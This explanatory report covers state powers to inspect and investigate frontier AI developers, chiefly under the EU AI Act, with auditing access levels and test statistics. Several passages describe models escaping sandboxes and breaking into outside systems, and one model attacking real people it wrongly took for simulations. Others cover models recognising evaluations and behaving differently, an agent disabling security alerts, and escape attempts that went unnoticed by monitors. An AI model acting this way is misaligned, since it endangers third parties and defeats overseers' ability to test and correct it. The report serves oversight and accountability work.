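# Inspection and investigation powers of state bodies over private AI developers

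## What is an inspection power, and which public bodies hold one?

An inspection power is the legal authority of officials to examine a private company's premises, records and products, and to question its people, without the company's consent. Governments have long held such powers over banks, slaughterhouses, drug factories and nuclear plants. Such powers over AI developers, the companies that train AI models, are new. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The office could only talk informally with these companies until 2 August 2026 (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). It sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory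 Powers*.

An early and difficult test of those powers came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped testing environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, had so far sent the two firms only requests for information and planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

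### How a frontier developer works

Frontier developers train the most capable models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the best. Staff first collect a huge number of examples from across the internet, then filter and clean them. In pre-training, many computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Further training, much of it dependent on human labelling, shapes how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, notes that these stages often overlap and that different companies sometimes carry them out.

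Developers test a model during and after training. Over the same period, their staff also use it internally to write code, run experiments, or help train and monitor other models. They often run it as an agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer with little human direction. The company may then release the model, usually inside a product such as a chatbot. The finished product is an AI system, and EU law gives inspectors somewhat different powers over AI systems than over the models they are built on.

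An official who looks only at products on sale sees just the last stage of a long process. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators often need facts about a model's size, abilities and use to show that the law covers a company, but may have no authority to demand those facts until they have shown that it does.

### From a request to an order

Suppose a frontier developer announces that no model can escape its test environment. This environment, or sandbox, is a set of computers closed off from the internet and the company's other systems, where a model can try dangerous things, such as hacking practice targets, without affecting real systems. The claim can be false in at least two ways, and both happened in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in the sandbox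 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At Anthropic, some test machines had live internet access by mistake. What can an official find out about whether the developer's claim is true?

The mildest power is the "simple request", which Article 75a of the AI Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lets the AI Office send about certain AI systems. The company does not have to reply, but it can be fined for a false or misleading answer. A reply tells the official what the company is willing to put in writing. For example, a company that has said its system "cannot escape" its sandbox might write only that it "has not escaped in our tests". The more precise statement is useful because someone can later prove it false, but the official still does not know whether anyone at the company has tried to break the sandbox.

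A binding demand for documents goes further, because the company can now also be penalised for not answering or for leaving things out. The official can read the sandbox's design, the rules for deciding which models go inside one, incident reports and the logs of what models did there. From these, the official may learn that the company's own tests relied on weak attacks, or that its announcement covers less than it seemed to. Anthropic, for example, reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. But the official cannot see whether the machines match the documents. A design document for Anthropic's test machines would presumably have described isolated computers. Logs can also be incomplete. When METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, examined the OpenAI incident, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

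Outside testers usually send the model tasks over a connection and study its answers. An official who does this learns how good the model is at breaking into computers, and so how strong the sandbox has to be, but learns nothing about the sandbox itself. Charnock and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which evaluators instruct capable models to try to escape from the sandboxes the company actually uses, and measure how long a successful escape goes unnoticed. They have private evaluators in mind, but the method would work equally well for an official.

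One escape would disprove the announcement that models "cannot" get out of the sandbox, but a hundred failed attempts would not prove it, because the claim also covers models that nobody has trained yet and settings that an engineer may change next week. The official can conclude only that the tested models did not escape the tested configuration in a given number of attempts. Even that finding would be new, since Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of such an assessment when they wrote in September 2026. They expect developers to resist it because a map of a sandbox's controls is itself a security risk.

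Questioning staff brings out information that nobody wrote down. The engineer who runs the sandbox may know that a colleague opened a connection for an urgent test and never closed it, or that the alarm goes to a mailbox few people read. Bank supervisors use open questions for this purpose, asking managers how they became comfortable with a decision. But employees depend on the company for their living, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they may censor themselves or move delicate conversations to channels that evaluators cannot observe. An engineer can also sincerely believe that a sandbox is secure when it is not.

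A power to enter premises also lets officials inspect without warning. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products, includes this power. Surprise matters because a company that knows the date can tidy its files and brief its staff. In the sandbox case, an official at an engineer's desk could compare the settings in force that morning with those in the documents. The official would have to understand the settings, however, and the computers may be in a data centre far from the office, possibly in another country.

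How much physical presence matters is open to dispute. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that AI is closer to finance than to nuclear power in this respect, because officials can do almost all the work remotely, except for close study of a model's internals. It also concedes that no amount of access stops two employees from talking privately in person. Entry ranks as highly intrusive because the law has traditionally protected premises, but an official probably learns more about a sandbox from a live test, which may also expose more of the company's secrets.

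Inspectors copy and seal evidence to protect it against later changes. Sealing a room or a set of records means closing it for the length of the inspection so that nobody can alter what is inside. The law firm Orrick (2024) describes an EU competition case about industrial bags in which an employee destroyed a document. The fine rose by 10%, or €10.5 million, even though the company later produced a copy. Copied logs and settings let the official return to the sandbox as it stood on the day of the visit, when a specialist is available or after a second incident raises new questions. The copies cannot show activity that the company never recorded. They also reveal the sandbox's weak points, which makes the inspecting body a target for thieves.

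The last power is to order changes, such as cutting the test machines off from the internet or, in an extreme case, taking a model off the market. An order can make the sandbox safer but may give the official little information. Under the AI Act's rules for systems, the company must report what it has done to comply. But that report is still the company's own account of its sandbox, so an official who wants to know whether the repair works has to test again.

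All of this assumes that the law applies to the sandbox. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quoted a Commission official in October 2026 as saying that the office would not apply the AI Act's rules during the testing phase, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the power to check the announcement may begin only after it has proved false. Some lawyers doubt that the Act would apply even after a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

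### Inspection, investigation, audit and supervision

Writers on AI use "inspection" and "investigation" loosely, but the difference has legal consequences. An inspection is the examination itself, while an investigation is an inquiry into a suspected breach or a particular incident. Under Article 75a, the AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens an investigation, but it may use its inspection powers earlier. An official could therefore inspect the company's sandbox as a routine check, and would investigate after one of the company's models was found on an unknown party's server.

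An audit is a check against a stated standard, and either officials or a private firm can carry it out. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with deep access to confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. To audit the sandbox, an auditor would first have to settle what counts as secure enough, and there are few agreed answers to that question in AI.

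Supervision is continuing oversight. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines it as oversight in which officials gather information outside the normal investigatory process and have discretion over how to act on it. A supervisor might follow the sandbox through every change for years, offer informal advice about one weakness and delay a launch over another. Wills accepts that such discretion can become arbitrary, and that supervisors may defer too much to firms that know more and pay better than the state does.

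Access can also be voluntary, as much of the deepest access so far has been. In March 2026 Anthropic let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system it uses to monitor its own agents, and the exercise uncovered several unknown weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems in models before release and that the developers then dealt with them. Voluntary examinations can therefore be rigorous, but the company can influence when they happen, what they cover and what the public hears about them. It can also refuse, so a power to compel access matters most when a company is unwilling to give it. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with hacking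 abilities, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer.

### Who holds the powers

Product regulators check whether goods on the market meet safety rules. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), EU law gives them access to documentation, datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. It also lets them enter business premises, and acquire a product and take it apart to see how it works. The AI Office is a regulator of this kind.

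Data protection authorities protect personal information, and would ask whose data was used in training or leaked from a test. Some also have other duties. Britain's Information Commissioner, for example, can inspect certain digital service providers under network-security rules, which are reproduced in Prighter's *Power of inspection*. Under these rules, inspectors can copy or remove documents, and the company may have to pay for the inspection.

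Competition agencies look for abuse of market power. ABC News reported in *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* that the Commission's competition officials sent information requests to several large technology companies in 2024, followed by another about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Consumer agencies pursue misleading statements to customers, which might include an advertisement for an escape-proof sandbox. Prosecutors look for evidence of a crime and usually conduct searches under a court warrant.

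Legislatures call witnesses to help them make laws and oversee the government. They may question a developer's regulators rather than the developer itself. For example, at one session of its inquiry into AI governance, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned officials from Britain's telecoms and competition regulators. Technical institutes employ people who can test a frontier model. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute. When the Commission was still negotiating over Mythos, the institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested the model, and it had done so with the developer's agreement.

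Expertise and legal force are thus often held by different offices, which bears on the first of three questions about these powers. That question is how effective they can become against companies that know far more about their models than any official does. The second is whether an AI inspectorate meets the conditions set out in the theory of horizontal accountability, which is political scientists' account of how state bodies check one another. These conditions include independence and the ability to impose consequences. The third is how much of that theory still applies when the inspected party is a private firm, which has owners, trade secrets and rights it can assert in court against the inspector, and may be able to move its business elsewhere.

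## What must an inspector see to test a developer's claims?

Most of the evidence about a model is on the developer's computers, so researchers describe inspections by their level of access, meaning how much of the model and the company an examiner can see.

### Levels of access

The shallowest level, black-box access, allows only queries. An official can use them to test a claim that the model refuses to write attack code, because a single working program would refute it. Queries are not enough to test a claim that the model is unable to write such code, because the official may have asked badly or a filter outside the model may have blocked the answer. The official also has to trust that the answers come from the model under inspection.

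A model computes each answer in stages called layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. An official who can read these numbers may find information that isn't in the answer, such as signs that the model is treating the question as a test. Some arrangements also allow fine-tuning, or training the model a little further. Both methods help to test a claim that a model is not hiding an ability. If a small amount of extra training brings out real skill at hacking, the skill was probably there already. But neither method can establish whether the developer kept private medical records out of the training data.

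An official who has a model's weights and code can run it on government computers without the developer watching. The official could then compare its answers with the public product's to test a claim that customers get the same model the company submitted. But even an exact copy of one model gives no information about another model that the company never mentioned. Countries differ on whether an official may legally demand the weights.

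The deepest level of access covers the company's training records, logs, internal messages and staff. An inspector can use these to test a claim that the safety team approved a release before launch. This evidence cannot show how the model will behave in situations that have not yet come up, and it depends on someone having kept the records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documenting their training data as slow and optional.

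A private agreement from November 2026 shows that testing different claims requires different kinds of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subversion (covert work against the developer), whether hard tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Querying the models could answer only the question about hard tests, and only in part. For the rest, Apollo needs training data, records of changes made during training, flagged incidents and the monitoring system itself. OpenAI has agreed to provide material of each kind.

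An inspector may not be free to report everything it sees. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms also fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, as thezvi points out.

### When can more queries replace deeper access?

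*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts a 2024 disagreement among researchers over whether auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur called it a necessary minimum. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not. The result supported Casper's side, but it did not show which part of the extra access mattered or whether more queries could have substituted for that access.

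Goyal and colleagues tested how an auditor's access, data and compute affect an audit. Access ranged from the model's output alone, through the probabilities behind that output, to the model's layers, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor. Compute meant the size of the auditor's tool, a small neural network called a probe that they trained to carry out the audit. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

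The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate it by collecting more of them.

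For the second task, the researchers simulated a developer that cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored each probe by how often it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, even with 1,400 queries for each of the 1,500 models. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Queries beyond the first 100 or so made little difference.

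An official who suspects a company of tampering with a test should take this result seriously, but it probably understates what an inspector could detect through queries alone. The models were tiny and gave one-word answers, whereas a language model's reply runs to paragraphs, in which a substitution may leave traces.

The third task used real language models, four of them with published weights, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The probe had to decide whether a reply was a lie. Access to one layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe without access to any layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while a probe with access to one layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. For the Mistral model, however, more transcripts could make up for missing layers, and access to deeper layers kept raising the score.

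These high scores came from lies the researchers had told the models to tell. On lies that arose in other ways, the same probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one type of lie it was close to chance for two of the models. More transcripts usually lowered the scores on these other lies, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. An inspector would mostly be looking for lies that nobody had ordered, so the lower figure is more relevant.

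Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company could bargain with auditors by offering more queries and computing power in place of access to its model's internals. That trade would be reasonable in a fairness audit but poor where the company itself may be cheating. They tested no access beyond internal states, and leave for later work how much weights, training data or internal documents would help an auditor.

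### How much assurance does each kind of access buy?

Brundage and colleagues start by asking how much confidence the public needs in the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for the private audits they favour, and a state inspector could use the same scale. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it can still miss |
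|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; company statements; key staff | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal states; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff across several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
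| 3, high | Several years; millions of dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; relevant internal messages; any process or decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

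The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At level 1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2 the auditor checks them against direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying. At level 3 the auditor drops most of that trust and relies on "compute accounting", tracking where the company's computing power went so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the figures. Level 4 is meant for cases as demanding as an arms control treaty.

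Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

That timetable is awkward for state inspectors. A routine inspection can reasonably assume good faith, as level 2 does, but an investigation into whether a company lied needs something close to level 3, which Brundage and colleagues described as very difficult at best. Legal force may partly compensate, because an official may have the power to punish false answers, which a private auditor lacks. But the threat of punishment would not reveal a hidden training run to an official who had no reason to ask about one.

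### Why 3,000 clean runs may not be enough

Suppose a developer claims that its agent deletes a user's files without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent tasks would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 tasks. So if an official runs about 3,000 tasks and sees no failure, the official can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

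The number of clean runs needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. That is a lot of testing when a single run may be a programming task that lasts for hours, yet it may still be too little for a popular product. An agent that deletes files without permission once in 1,000 tasks would do so 1,000 times a day if it performed a million tasks a day.

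The calculation also depends on conditions that more runs cannot guarantee. The runs must be independent and resemble the tasks that users set, because repeating one task 3,000 times shows only how the agent handles that task. The official's checking method must also catch every failure. If it catches only half, the official needs 6,000 clean runs. Most importantly, the agent must behave in the test as it does in use. The calculation limits the failure rate only under test conditions, so if the agent fails ten times as often with real users, the official has shown only that it fails them less than once in 100 tasks.

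### When a model suspects a test

Models increasingly notice that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest findings in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

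A model that raises the possibility of a test does not necessarily change its behavior. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it raises the possibility, fails at its ordinary rate otherwise, and never raises it with real users. If it raised the possibility in 96% of runs, only 120 of the official's 3,000 runs would help estimate its ordinary failure rate. A clean result would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 40, and the official would need 75,000 runs instead of 3,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

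Access to internal states can show how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, even when it writes nothing about that suspicion. Anthropic's readings of these states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

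Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and all six models did worse in the test than in real use. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' output described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

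A model's performance seems to depend on what it thinks the test is about. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took a genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the study suggests that recognizing a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

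A developer could use that finding to dismiss any bad result by saying the model knew it was in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation, because a model that wrongly takes real people for simulations is also dangerous outside a test. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

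Records of real use avoid much of this problem, since models voice suspicion less often in real use. They also contain failures that no test designer would have thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to security alerts as well and turned them off. The same arithmetic applies to these records, but a busy service produces 3,000 real tasks very quickly. An official with access to the logs could therefore look for much rarer failures than any practical test would reveal.

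Logs also have limits. When a safeguard blocks a bad action, the logs don't show what the model would have done next, and OpenAI warns that its staff may not use a model the way anyone else does. A model that nobody has used yet has no logs. OpenAI partly gets round this by removing identifying details from old conversations and replaying them with the new model. But another model has to simulate the responses of any software tools involved, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation to the model being tested.

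Failures are also becoming harder to spot in the logs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In AISI's most weakly defended simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. As 凤凰网 notes, that figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a version with its safeguards switched off. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. The written reasoning that an inspector reads in a log may therefore leave out the part that mattered.

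An inspector therefore needs both tests and logs. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its safety test also tended to do better in real use, so a test can help an inspector compare two models even when the failure rate it gives is unreliable. To estimate the actual failure rate, the inspector needs the logs.

### Secrets, theft and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons to resist giving inspectors access. Rivals would value their training methods. Goyal and colleagues list research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a competing model on its answers. Deeper access is riskier, because a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Logs contain users' private conversations, which privacy law may prevent a company from sharing. An auditor who works for several companies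 might also carry secrets from one to another.

Most of the technical proposals bring the inspector to the model, so the model never has to leave the company. Brundage and colleagues borrow the "clean room" from company mergers, where a separate team studies confidential files in an isolated setting and takes no part in decisions that those files could influence. Inspectors can work at the company's offices on monitored computers, and different people can examine different parts of the business so that nobody sees everything. An AI system could summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share, but the inspector would then have to trust that system.

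On-site inspection protects the developer, but if the company owns the room and the computers, its staff may be able to watch the tests, learn the questions and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company cannot observe or influence. One way to build them is with secure enclaves, hardware that hides a computation even from the machine's owner. The developer's weights and the official's questions could then both stay secret. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

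A company can also limit what it reveals by giving inspectors only the access that a particular question requires. For most of the models that Goyal and colleagues studied, one layer provided most of the benefit in detecting lies. In such cases, a developer might let officials read that layer on site without handing over the weights. The Mistral model was an exception, so a general rule should not limit inspectors to one layer. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

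## What can the European Union make an AI developer open?

In the European Union, a company that refuses to show officials its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. What officials can inspect depends on whether they are examining a model or an AI system. The AI Act gives them deep technical access to models but no right to enter buildings. For some AI systems, it also lets them enter offices, copy files and question staff, but only at premises in the EU.

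### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Act's powers over models are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines). The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market the model's "provider".

The AI Office normally starts by talking to the provider. The European Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It describes them as a first tool of choice and says the office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before each formal step, but none of the four articles obliges a company to take part in one.

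Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation that the Act already obliges it to keep, along with any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, can also prompt a request if it shows that the information is necessary and proportionate for its work. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

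Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office headed its first requests "Simple request for information". Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026, five days earlier than Mondaq does. The heading is confusing because a company may ignore a "simple request" about an AI system. Article 91 has no voluntary category, so a model provider that took the heading literally could be fined for not replying.

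Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the rules for AI models. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers.

Article 92 lets officials evaluate the model themselves. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then evaluate the model only if the company's answers under Article 91 were insufficient to assess its compliance, or if the office wants to investigate the dangers of a model "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models and others with a similar impact. In the second case, the office need not ask for documents first. A formal alert from the scientific panel is the most obvious trigger, but the article does not require one.

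Under Article 93, the Commission can ask any provider to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for foreign companies, a representative in the EU. It can ask for safety measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for this the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires more evidence for asking a company to make a dangerous model safer than for asking it to take the model off the market. A court would probably reject that reading, since EU law requires any measure to be proportionate. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

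Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or misstates information, denies access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would come to more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also gives a lower maximum, of 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. His figures match the maximum that Article 99 sets for false answers about AI systems.

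Article 101 gives the Commission the power to fine a company, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The article doesn't grant a power to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day that a company refuses to comply. It mentions them only in a sentence about how to set amounts. A rich company could therefore decide to pay a fine rather than open its model, although the Commission must take the length of the refusal into account when setting the fine.

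The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to follow its information requests quickly with evaluations, fines and market removal. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their open letter, which two members of the European Parliament and several researchers joined. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU must learn to verify declarations about computing use and test results. The four articles give the Commission a legal basis for much of that work, but it also requires people able to do it.

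### What officials can see of a model

Article 92 mentions source code and APIs, the connections through which other programs use a model. It leaves the details to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under these rules, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It may also include every level of access the company's own employees have. Unlike OpenAI's private evaluators, the Commission can demand such access in a binding decision.

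That decision must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which matters because a company could make thousands of test runs impractical by offering a slow one. The regulation separately forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission may tell the company to switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model, because the developer could otherwise learn the test questions. The order can go only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Without logs, the company may not notice that a thief has taken over an official's account, and it would have no record of its own with which to dispute the results.

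Companies have two grounds for resisting a broad demand. First, the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would struggle to justify taking a model's weights to measure a fairness gap it could estimate with queries. Second, a company might argue that the implementing regulation exceeds the Act, since the Commission may use such a regulation to fill in a law but not to extend it, and Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could reply that the article allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", of which source code is only one example.

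Even employee-level access to a model does not obviously include the company's internal messages or the minutes of a meeting about whether to release it. The Commission would have to request those under Article 91 and rely on the company to find them and hand them over. Officials also have no power to make an engineer answer questions. If they want to examine a model that is still in testing, they first face a dispute over whether the Act applies to it.

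The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or a public tender, or take them directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The company under examination can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

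These conditions will be hard to meet because the people with the most practice at testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers. Apollo Research, for example, would have to explain its work inside OpenAI. No single tie automatically disqualifies an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up in exchange for experience. It may also have few alternatives. In May 2026, Christoph described the office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". He cited a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

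### Emergencies, replies and deadlines

The Commission can send requests and carry out evaluations before it formally opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, if it makes a prima facie finding of a breach (one that looks sound on first examination) and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

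Like the access to weights, this emergency power appears in the implementing regulation and not in the Act's articles on models. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the failures that can be fined. If a company ignored one, the Commission would probably have to fine it for the underlying breach, or make a separate request under Article 93 and fine it for refusing.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. An earlier draft allowed only 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. Three weeks is a short time to repeat an evaluation that may have taken officials months, but the company can ask for an extension if it gives reasons.

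The company cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read most of the rest without redactions, as long as they do not show it to the company. The engineers who know the model best may therefore be unable to read evidence from, say, a rival or a cloud supplier, and have to rely on an outsider to spot technical mistakes in it.

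The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the company gave it misleading information or the model's risks have changed significantly.

### When officials can come through the door

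The rules for AI systems are closer to those of a traditional inspectorate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75 of the Act in July and added Articles 75a to 75d. The AI Office now has sole charge of systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine, such as an assistant inside a social network. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including those in medical devices and critical infrastructure.

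Before an inspection, the office informs the authority of the country concerned. The office must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice. Its officials may then enter the company's business premises in the Union and examine books and data on any medium. They may take copies, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or records. If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials and can call the police.

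Some countries require a judge to authorise such an entry. The judge must check that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the office why it suspects a breach. But the judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the office's file, because only the Court of Justice can review the decision's legality. This arrangement works poorly for a routine visit, because the office would have little to say if the judge asked why it suspected a breach.

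The office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. That would be valuable after an incident involving an agent, since agents can produce huge logs that a company might otherwise routinely delete. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for such an order for models.

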